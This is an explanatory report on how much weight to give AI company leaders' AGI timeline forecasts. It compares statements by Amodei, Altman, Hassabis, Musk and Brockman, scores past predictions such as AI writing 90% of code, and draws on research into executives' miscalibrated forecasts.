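# How Much Weight AI Company Leaders' AGI Timelines Deserve as Evidence

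## What have AI company leaders said about when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Companies trying to build it include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders often say publicly when they expect to succeed. Forecasters call such a prediction a timeline, whether it is a date, a range of years or a probability.

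These leaders see unreleased models, research results and spending plans that outsiders do not. They also raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments, all of which is easier if people believe that AGI is close. When one of them names a date, listeners have to weigh that inside knowledge against that incentive to decide how far to believe the claim.

A simple tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely someone is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a waiter tells a diner that the fish is fresh. If it came in this morning, the waiter will almost certainly say so. If it came in three days ago, the waiter still has to sell it and might say the same thing eight times in ten. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, so a diner who started at even odds should now put the chance of fresh fish at about 56%. If the diner instead heard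 this from a friend in the kitchen who would call old fish fresh only one time in ten, the ratio would be 10 and the chance about 91%. A ratio of exactly 1 means the statement is no evidence. The ratio can be low even if the waiter is honest, because a waiter who sincerely thinks all the fish is fresh would say the same thing.

The diner at least knows what "fresh fish" means. With AGI, listeners first have to establish what the speaker predicted and how firmly.

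### The statements and their dates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reproduces the key passages. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that Amodei gave a window of two to three years at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away, but could be considerably further off.

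Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less specific. In a January 2025 blog post, he expressed confidence about how to build AGI but gave no date. That September he named 2030 in an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*, as Fortune reported. In July 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that he thought AGI was very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August he spoke to TIME about having an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in a briefing that AGI had arrived, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

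Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used to give longer timelines than these rivals. In 2025 he spoke of five to ten years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, traces how he then shortened his estimate in three steps between April and October 2026. The exact path is uncertain because, according to Kanchwala, other outlets cite longer estimates from Davos and from a February summit in India.

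| Date | Speaker and setting | Forecast (exact words in quotation marks) | Level of AI meant, and any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for well over a decade | Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | By 2028 | AGI; 50% |
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay, quoted by Redwood Research | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| January 2025 | Altman, blog post | "confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI as OpenAI has traditionally understood it; no date |
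| January 2025 | Amodei, Davos, reported by Kanchwala | Within two to three years | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" |
| September 2025 | Altman, *Die Welt*, reported by Fortune | "I'd be very surprised" if it did not exist by 2030 | "extraordinarily capable models" that do things people cannot |
| September 2025 | Musk, reported by Fortune | By 2026 | AI smarter than the smartest human |
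| January 2026 | Amodei, essay | Perhaps one to two years, possibly much longer | Powerful AI |
| April 2026 | Hassabis, interview, reported by 澎湃新闻 | Within five years | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind; "very likely" (translated) |
| June 2026 | Hassabis, Stanford business school, reported by 澎湃新闻 | Three to five years, give or take one | As above |
| July 2026 | Altman, podcast, reported by 龙 | "Very close" (translated) | AGI |
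| August 2026 | Altman, TIME interview | An internal system by the end of 2026 | AGI |
| September 2026 | Brockman, press briefing, reported by Fried | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Left to users to judge |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, *Wall Street Journal*, reported by Kanchwala | Two to three years: "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | Human-level cognition across the full range of abilities |

Legg's forecast is the only one in the list with a numerical probability. It is also tied to a fixed calendar year, which makes it easy to track over time. Forecasts given as a number of years from now have to be converted to dates first, because that number should shrink as time passes even if the speaker has learned nothing. Hassabis's window ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031 in June, and from late 2028 to late 2029 in October. The near end moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty, so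 Hassabis did change the forecast. Amodei said two to three years in January 2025 and one to two years in January 2026, but both statements point to 2027 or 2028.

### What the speakers mean by AGI

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes how the meaning of the term has shifted. In the 1990s, a small community of researchers used it for machines that could think across many subjects, an ambition most of the field had given up on. They treated generality as separate from skill. In their terms, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. By that definition, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, still doesn't call current systems AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should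 not have to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. So people who agree about what the machines can do may still place the arrival of AGI several years in the past or some way in the future, depending on how they define it.

Company leaders have not settled on a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition. They also argue that the definitions vary in ways that suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. Even if they are wrong about that, nobody can check a forecast of when AGI will arrive if the forecaster has not said what AGI is.

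When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Several outlets put the line in their headlines, but Brockman had hedged the claim considerably. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman described AGI's arrival as a personal belief and left readers to decide for themselves, adding "I think we're there." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account from The New Stack in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a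 "mission concept or spiritual concept."

A few days before, Altman had reportedly called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The wording comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a bot-written blog post that lists the Guardian among its sources, so it deserves some caution. If the quotation is accurate, one of OpenAI's two most senior figures dismissed the term in the same week that the other used it to name a new era.

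Press coverage of the launch also carried two different OpenAI definitions of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) set Brockman's remark beside the charter's test of economically valuable work, while Constantin gave the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could meet one definition and fail the other. It might beat most people on hard exams but be unable to do most paid jobs from beginning to end. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), specialists consulted in Australia disputed the claim that the AGI era had arrived. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone.

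Seven weeks after the launch, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away. His standard is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and his proposed test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. He also expects AGI to reason consistently and offer original ideas, which he sees as a difference from current models, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). Brockman and Hassabis could agree completely on what Astra can do and still give dates years apart, and the average of those dates would match neither view.

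Anthropic has been more explicit than most AI companies about the kind of system it has in mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use every tool available to a remote worker and carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." This is a much higher bar than matching people at most cognitive work, so someone could consistently expect AGI in 2027 and powerful AI several years later.

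Even this description leaves gaps. It is unclear whether "days or weeks" refers to the time a person would need for the task or to the time the machine spends on it, a difference that matters a good deal if the machine works fifty times faster. Redwood Research tried to operationalise the prediction, that is, to restate it so that observers could agree on whether it came true. On its reading, powerful AI should be able to do three things:

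- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human staff would have managed;
- do virtually all the scientific research work that can be done remotely, at any given company in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely, though not necessarily all of them at once, since there may be too few chips.

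Redwood Research would count the prediction as false if AI systems obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. It considers the automation of AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at the companies. Outsiders could learn the answer late, because the prediction covers systems that exist but that a company has not yet released.

### "Could", "expect" and "will"

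How carefully a statement is worded depends partly on its setting. In an interview, the speaker answers on the spot, and a journalist then chooses which words to print. Altman told *Die Welt* that it would be very surprising if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things "that we ourselves cannot do". In Fortune's headline on the story, this became a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. That is a larger claim, because a program can do things people cannot without surpassing human intelligence, as chess programs have long done. Speakers at public events also tend towards showmanship. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, an investor in AI, announced that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the White House press conference that launched Stargate, a huge data-centre project.

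An essay's author can qualify every claim, and Amodei wrote in his that powerful AI might take much longer than the earliest date. A formal submission to government is a statement from the company to officials who may act on its advice, and it stays on file. Companies word legal filings even more carefully, because investors can sue over a material misstatement in a document such as Anthropic's share prospectus.

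Goals should also be separated from forecasts, because a company may sensibly aim for a date that it has only a modest chance of meeting. In autumn 2025, OpenAI published an internal target of automated AI research by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company plans around such dates and "may be quite wrong about them." Redwood Research could not tell how much of the target was prediction and how much was ambition.

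How much evidence a forecast provides also depends on its verb. "AGI could arrive by 2027" is compatible with a probability of 10% or of 60%, and if 2027 passes without AGI, the speaker was not wrong. "We expect AGI by 2027" ordinarily means that the speaker thinks it more likely than not. "AGI will arrive by 2027" expresses near certainty, so a single failure counts heavily against it. Almost anyone in the industry who thinks early AGI is possible would be willing to say "could", whether or not it is really coming, so the word provides little evidence. A firm "will" risks the speaker's reputation, so a cautious person would be much more likely to say it with good grounds than without them.

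Anthropic used "could," "expect" and "will" in its March 2025 statements about when powerful AI would arrive. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for advice on a national AI plan, and Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission of 6 March that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." Anthropic's summary on its website says that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027."

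Critics have said the summary makes the stronger claim of the two texts, and a comparison supports them. The summary replaces "could" with "expect" and "will". It also drops "as soon as", which turns the earliest plausible date into the expected one, and narrows the window from any time in 2027 to early 2027. It then credits the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Redwood Research found the discrepancy strange because Anthropic's other statements are weaker.

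But Anthropic also made an unhedged prediction on the first page of the submission: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029, and Redwood Research took the sentence to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by that date. Quoting only the milder sentence about 2026 and 2027 therefore understates what Anthropic told officials, though quoting only the website overstates how soon it told them to expect the technology. The submission also defines powerful AI slightly differently from Amodei's essay, leaving out the millions of copies and the superhuman speed.

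Semafor then reported that Amodei "expects powerful AI systems will reach consumers as early as next year." This combines the summary's confident verbs with the submission's earliest-date phrasing, and adds a prediction of commercial release that appears in neither text. Because there were so many wordings, Redwood Research had to guess what probability Anthropic assigned to powerful AI by early 2027, and settled on about 50%.

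## How have their earlier forecasts turned out?

The deadlines for some of the leaders' forecasts have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened. But whether a forecast was right can depend on what one counts. The best-documented example is a prediction about computer code that Dario Amodei made in March 2025.

### Amodei's prediction about code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, although programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. The first forecast came due in September 2025. The second came due in March 2026, but it is hard to prove wrong because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

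Amodei did not say whose code his prediction covered. In September 2025 he said AI was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Several news articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of the code across the whole company.

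That October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim. Ryan Greenblatt, who also wrote Redwood's analysis of Anthropic's AGI forecast, gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by applying the prediction only to Anthropic. Greenblatt counted merged code, meaning lines that engineers add to a shared codebase for colleagues to use or customers to run. From public statements and conversations with employees, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of it, though a minority of teams were near 90%. The company-wide share was also closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts, but few people would take "the code" to mean that.

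So the prediction had failed on the most natural reading. A forecast of "three to six months" presumably means a best guess of about four and a half, and Greenblatt expected the true figure to be 9 to 15 months, or two to three times as long.

Greenblatt also guessed that a full forecast of his own would have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei. One forecaster gains a bit on another by giving the actual outcome twice as much probability. Greenblatt took Amodei's words to mean a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A little over one bit therefore means that Greenblatt would have put the chance of failure somewhat above 70%. With this likelihood ratio of about 2, a listener who had thought the two equally good forecasters should now favour Greenblatt by about two to one. That is a real but modest change, even though many people treated the prediction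 as a humiliation.

The share kept rising in 2026. In January Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written 100% of his code for over two months, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). The first careful company-wide figure came in June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a higher figure of "90%-plus" on a podcast, as TechSpot reported. According to a footnote in Anthropic's essay, leaders' estimates of 90% or more are higher because they include scripts and experimental code. The footnote adds that the 80% figure is conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code comes from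 other automatic tools rather than people.

Estimates of how much code AI writes outside Anthropic are mostly guesswork. The blogger John Gruber saved Amodei's prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Instead, he concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code, though much of it was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

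| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI | Delay after September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on Anthropic's most automated teams | Near 90% by October 2025 | A month at most |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Perhaps close to 90% in October 2025; leaders said 90% or more in 2026 | Between a month and several months |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025; more than 80% in May 2026 | Probably eight months or more |
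| All new code anywhere | Perhaps 90% in March 2026, on Gruber's guess | About six months, if the guess is right |

On most readings, Amodei's forecast therefore came true months late, and Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months looks about right or slightly too early for merged code. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how close it is to replacing programmers. AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, which raises its share of code much more than it raises useful output. In 2025, when Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code, employees estimated that it sped them up by only 20 to 40%, according to Redwood Research. Greenblatt thought engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code.

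Greenblatt was less worried by the aggressive forecast than by Amodei's later claim that it had come true, and advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. Greenblatt did trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, because more people check them. The June essay states its measure and includes a footnote, which puts it much closer to that standard than the remark to Benioff.

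### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is still open. In November 2025, Greenblatt gave it a probability of about 6%, against the roughly 50% he attributed to Anthropic. His main reason was the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a system that often fails at a two-day task is far from running a research programme by itself. Greenblatt expected the figure to be about half as long for real work inside an AI company, which is messier than a test.

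If Anthropic was right, waiting until mid-2027 to find out would leave little time to prepare. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, therefore estimated what should happen along the way if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, and compressed its remaining events into about 60% of the time. The resulting milestones are an outsider's guess at what Anthropic should expect, since the company had published none of its own except Amodei's remarks about code.

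The checkpoints use two measures: the length of engineering task that AI can usually complete inside the company, and how much AI speeds up research engineers. A speed-up of 3 means that AI is as valuable to the company as having its engineers do everything, including meetings, three times as fast.

| Checkpoint | Speed-up of engineers | Tasks AI usually completes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work | Roughly met |
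| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work | Speed-up uncertain; task length not shown |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work | Speed-up possible; task length missed |
| December 2026 | Virtually full automation of research engineering | Virtually all of them | Not met |

Progress was close to the timeline in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The uncertainty range is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. Halving the 12-hour estimate, as Greenblatt suggested, gives six hours, a little less than a working day.

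Estimates of the speed-up varied much more. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff that month, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then an internal model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt guessed 1.55 times for all technical work and 1.75 times for research engineering in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He added that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, he would halve his five-year estimate of the time until AI contributes more to AI research than people do.

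Greenblatt's later estimate of the speed-up, 1.75, almost exactly matches the March checkpoint in the timeline built for Anthropic. He had expected that speed-up at the end of 2026, so by his own estimate progress ran about eight months ahead of his forecast.

By June the evidence was thinner. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this much extra code implied that researchers were working more than twice as fast, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed with the assumptions. On task length, Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding work, as judged by another copy of Claude. Its example was a fault that Claude fixed in two hours and that would have taken a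 person two or three days, which is still well short of two weeks.

The September checkpoint fell during the closest look any outsider has had at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance explained roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been.

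To compare this with the checkpoint, one has to convert the speed of progress into the speed of staff. Greenblatt had offered a rough formula in April. If AI makes staff *L* times as fast, then

overall progress speeds up by ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓.

The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. The last third represents progress that comes from larger training runs and does not depend on staff speed. Under this formula, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast for progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt expected engineers to gain more than other staff, so their speedup could be close to the factor of 5 that the September checkpoint required.

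This calculation is fragile. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for the same proportion of the acceleration across that range, the formula implies that staff work between less than 2 and about 8 times as fast. The low end would put Anthropic back at the March checkpoint, and the high end would put it well beyond September's. The central estimate also falls from 2 to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter themselves.

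The September requirement for task length is easier to judge. AI was supposed to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The data do not cover Anthropic, but Anthropic would need to be far ahead of both companies to have met the requirement.

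AI did progress faster than forecast on large programming tasks with easily checked results. Greenblatt had tentatively forecast that in October or November 2026, AI would be able to write huge programs of this kind from scratch, such as a new version of a major compiler. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described AI doing 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on each of two large software projects after an hour or two of initial human guidance. The code was of low quality, and the AI often made poor choices about what to do next. It could recover from these mistakes by running tests and trying again, which is much harder when nobody can easily test for success.

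Greenblatt admitted that his November forecasts had been wrong on this point. He had expected AI to manage tasks with easily checked results that were about four times as long as METR's figures, but the true factor seemed to be around twenty. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He would have updated more if the June checkpoint had come true in full, but even then he would have put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15%.

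The December checkpoint calls for virtually full automation of research engineering, and AI has not reached it. In November, Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, which implies they did not think one existed yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so the next checkpoints may be harder to score.

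### Which parts of "powerful AI" exist in December 2026

AI has some of the abilities in Amodei's description of powerful AI, including his first example, proving unsolved mathematical theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by one of its own models that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Both results go well beyond what most Nobel laureates could do in mathematics, and both arrived before the end of the period Amodei forecast.

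AI can also write difficult programs from scratch, at least when their correctness is easy to test, and it can work without supervision for days. Ten thousand agents is a large team, but far fewer than the millions of copies Amodei described.

Models still cannot do these things across most fields, including work where success is hard to define. In June Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Its researchers looked at 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the colleague's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the colleague had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

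None of Greenblatt's three tests has clearly been met. AI research still depends on people, and no company has shown that AI can take over most remote scientific research or office work. A hidden model could have passed the first test. But METR saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models as late as October, and it described AI that was speeding up Anthropic's researchers, with no sign that they had become unnecessary.

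The forecast can therefore still come true, but only if progress is extremely fast. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year, and on his timeline AI research would have to be almost fully automated by February.

If Anthropic misses the date, it will matter whether it misses by one year or ten. The 2026 evidence makes a short delay much more plausible than it seemed when Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance. Anthropic has also sounded more cautious than some outsiders on a closely related question. It wrote in its November share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)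 similarly considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Musk's and Altman's dated claims

Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That did not happen, if "smarter" means better than the best person at every kind of thinking. By September 2025, he had changed his forecast to 2026.

Musk's forecasts about Tesla's cars have a longer record. In October 2016, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no such demonstration took place by then. At a Tesla event in April 2019, he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year, without anyone in the car to supervise. Tesla began offering paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, about five years late, with a small fleet in Austin, Texas, and an employee supervising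 in each car.

Sam Altman's claims are more hedged and harder to score. In the same January 2025 post that expressed confidence about building AGI, he wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most companies saw no such change that year, but agents did begin to do real work in software. Anthropic dates the start of its own surge in code to 2025, when Claude began running programs as well as suggesting them. Altman's forecast would be a miss if judged on the whole economy, though it might count as half right for programming. Because he said only that the change "may" happen, neither result strictly proves him wrong.

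In October 2025, Altman announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, as a step towards the fully automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman said that OpenAI might totally fail at it. It is unclear whether OpenAI missed the goal, because interns differ a great deal in how much they can do alone. OpenAI's staff were using AI for real research tasks by the autumn of 2026, which may be enough for an intern who works under close direction. But if an intern should be able to reliably finish a project of several weeks, the short task lengths in the data that Naam analyses are evidence that OpenAI missed the goal.

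Some forecasts came true on time. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". AI's results in mathematics that year fulfilled this forecast more dramatically than many outsiders expected. Ajeya Cotra, for example, predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but by summer she considered that forecast doubtful at best, according to Planned Obsolescence. Amodei said on a podcast in August 2023 that within two or three years, an hour's conversation with an AI could be like talking to a generally well-educated person. Chatbots reached that standard at about the time he said they could.

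Both successful forecasts concern what an AI system can do when someone uses it. Altman's claim about the workforce and Musk's about robotaxis also required companies, customers or regulators to change how they work, which took longer. Amodei's prediction about code falls in between, and came true first on the teams that had reorganised their work most around AI.

### What public scorecards measure

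AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. On 15 August 2026, it listed twelve forecasts, but only five had been settled. One was a hit and four were misses, for a success rate of 20%.

Only three of the five forecasts came from people running AI companies, and all three missed: Amodei's on code, Musk's on superhuman AI and Altman's on agents. The one correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the companies, who had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, which was enough for gold. The remaining miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

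Zero out of three and one out of five are both poor measures of accuracy because the samples are tiny. Even if the five forecasts were a random sample, one hit would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 72%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample is also far from random, because surprising forecasts attract more attention than dull ones and fail more often. Executives' forecasts that next year's model will be somewhat better than this year's have an excellent record but rarely make headlines. Forecasts with the nearest deadlines are also judged first, so the early results tend to come from the most aggressive claims. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years, which he has since shortened, is still pending on the site.

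The results also depend on how forecasts are graded. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger tests this by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes Hinton's advice to stop training them, but hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read scans better than people do. Testing his technical claim requires comparing software and radiologists on the same scans. The label for Altman's forecast, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", leaves out the word "may", so a possibility is graded as a promise.

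Very different errors also count the same in a hit rate. Amodei predicted a change that did come, at least at Anthropic, but some months later than he expected. Hinton expected demand for radiologists to collapse, but it grew. If a forecaster is usually right about what will happen, and it tends to take longer than predicted by a fairly steady factor, listeners can adjust the dates and still learn something. Amodei's record on code fits that description, though it is only one case. This adjustment doesn't help with someone like Musk, who pushed back his deadline for superhuman AI by a year in less than a year.

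## How accurate are company executives' forecasts in general?

AI leaders' record is too short to show how often they are wrong, or why. But researchers have been able to check tens of thousands of forecasts by executives in other industries against results. Some of these executives sincerely overestimated how much they knew about the future. Others had an audience to influence, and researchers treat the resulting errors as strategic bias. An overconfident executive can be wrong in either direction, but one with something to sell will usually be wrong in the direction that helps the sale.

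### Ranges that are too narrow

The best evidence on sincere overconfidence comes from Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If their confidence had been justified, the actual return would have landed between the two figures 80% of the time. Across 13,346 forecasts, it did so only 36.3% of the time. This mismatch between confidence and results is called miscalibration.

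The executives' ranges were far too narrow, at about 14.5 percentage points on average. A range wide enough for 80% of the yearly returns between 1950 and 2011 would have spanned 42.2 points. Optimism alone doesn't explain the misses, because the return fell below their range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time.

The executives' narrow ranges do not seem to result from being bad at estimating numbers. The researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. The answer is 20, and people who got it badly wrong did not give noticeably narrower ranges than people who got it right.

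The finance chiefs' forecasts also had no detectable power to predict the S&P 500. The researchers asked about the index partly because finance chiefs have no inside knowledge of it. AI leaders do have inside knowledge of AI, so this result is only weak evidence about their forecasts.

A 2007 survey is more relevant because it asked the executives about their own companies. Their ranges for what that year's investments would earn implied a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of only 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for public companies' actual returns on invested capital. This comparison is rough, because the researchers never saw how the projects turned out. But the executives who were most overconfident about the market also tended to be the most overconfident about their own projects, so knowing a business well did not eliminate their overconfidence.

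Executives also remained overconfident as they gained experience. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey to 2017 and followed executives who had answered repeatedly. Their average forecast was almost exactly right, at 5% a year, but their 80% ranges contained the outcome only 31.5% of the time, and only 24% of the time in the surveys added since 2011. After a miss, executives widened their next range by about two percentage points, when they needed to widen it by more than twenty. They adjusted less with each miss, and by the ninth they did not adjust at all. The executives who were initially most overconfident learned the least.

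If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a range that holds the outcome 36% of the time must be about 2.7 times as wide to hold it 80% of the time. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI in two to three years would then become roughly one to four years. This is only an illustration, since Hassabis did not attach a probability to his range, but it shows that correcting for this kind of overconfidence makes both a very early and a late arrival more plausible. Simply moving the date back corrects for a different error, the tendency to predict dates that are too early.

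*CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (Hribar and Yang, 2016) looks for overconfidence in management guidance, the forecasts companies publish of their own results. Hribar and Yang could not ask chief executives how confident they felt, so they used two indirect measures.

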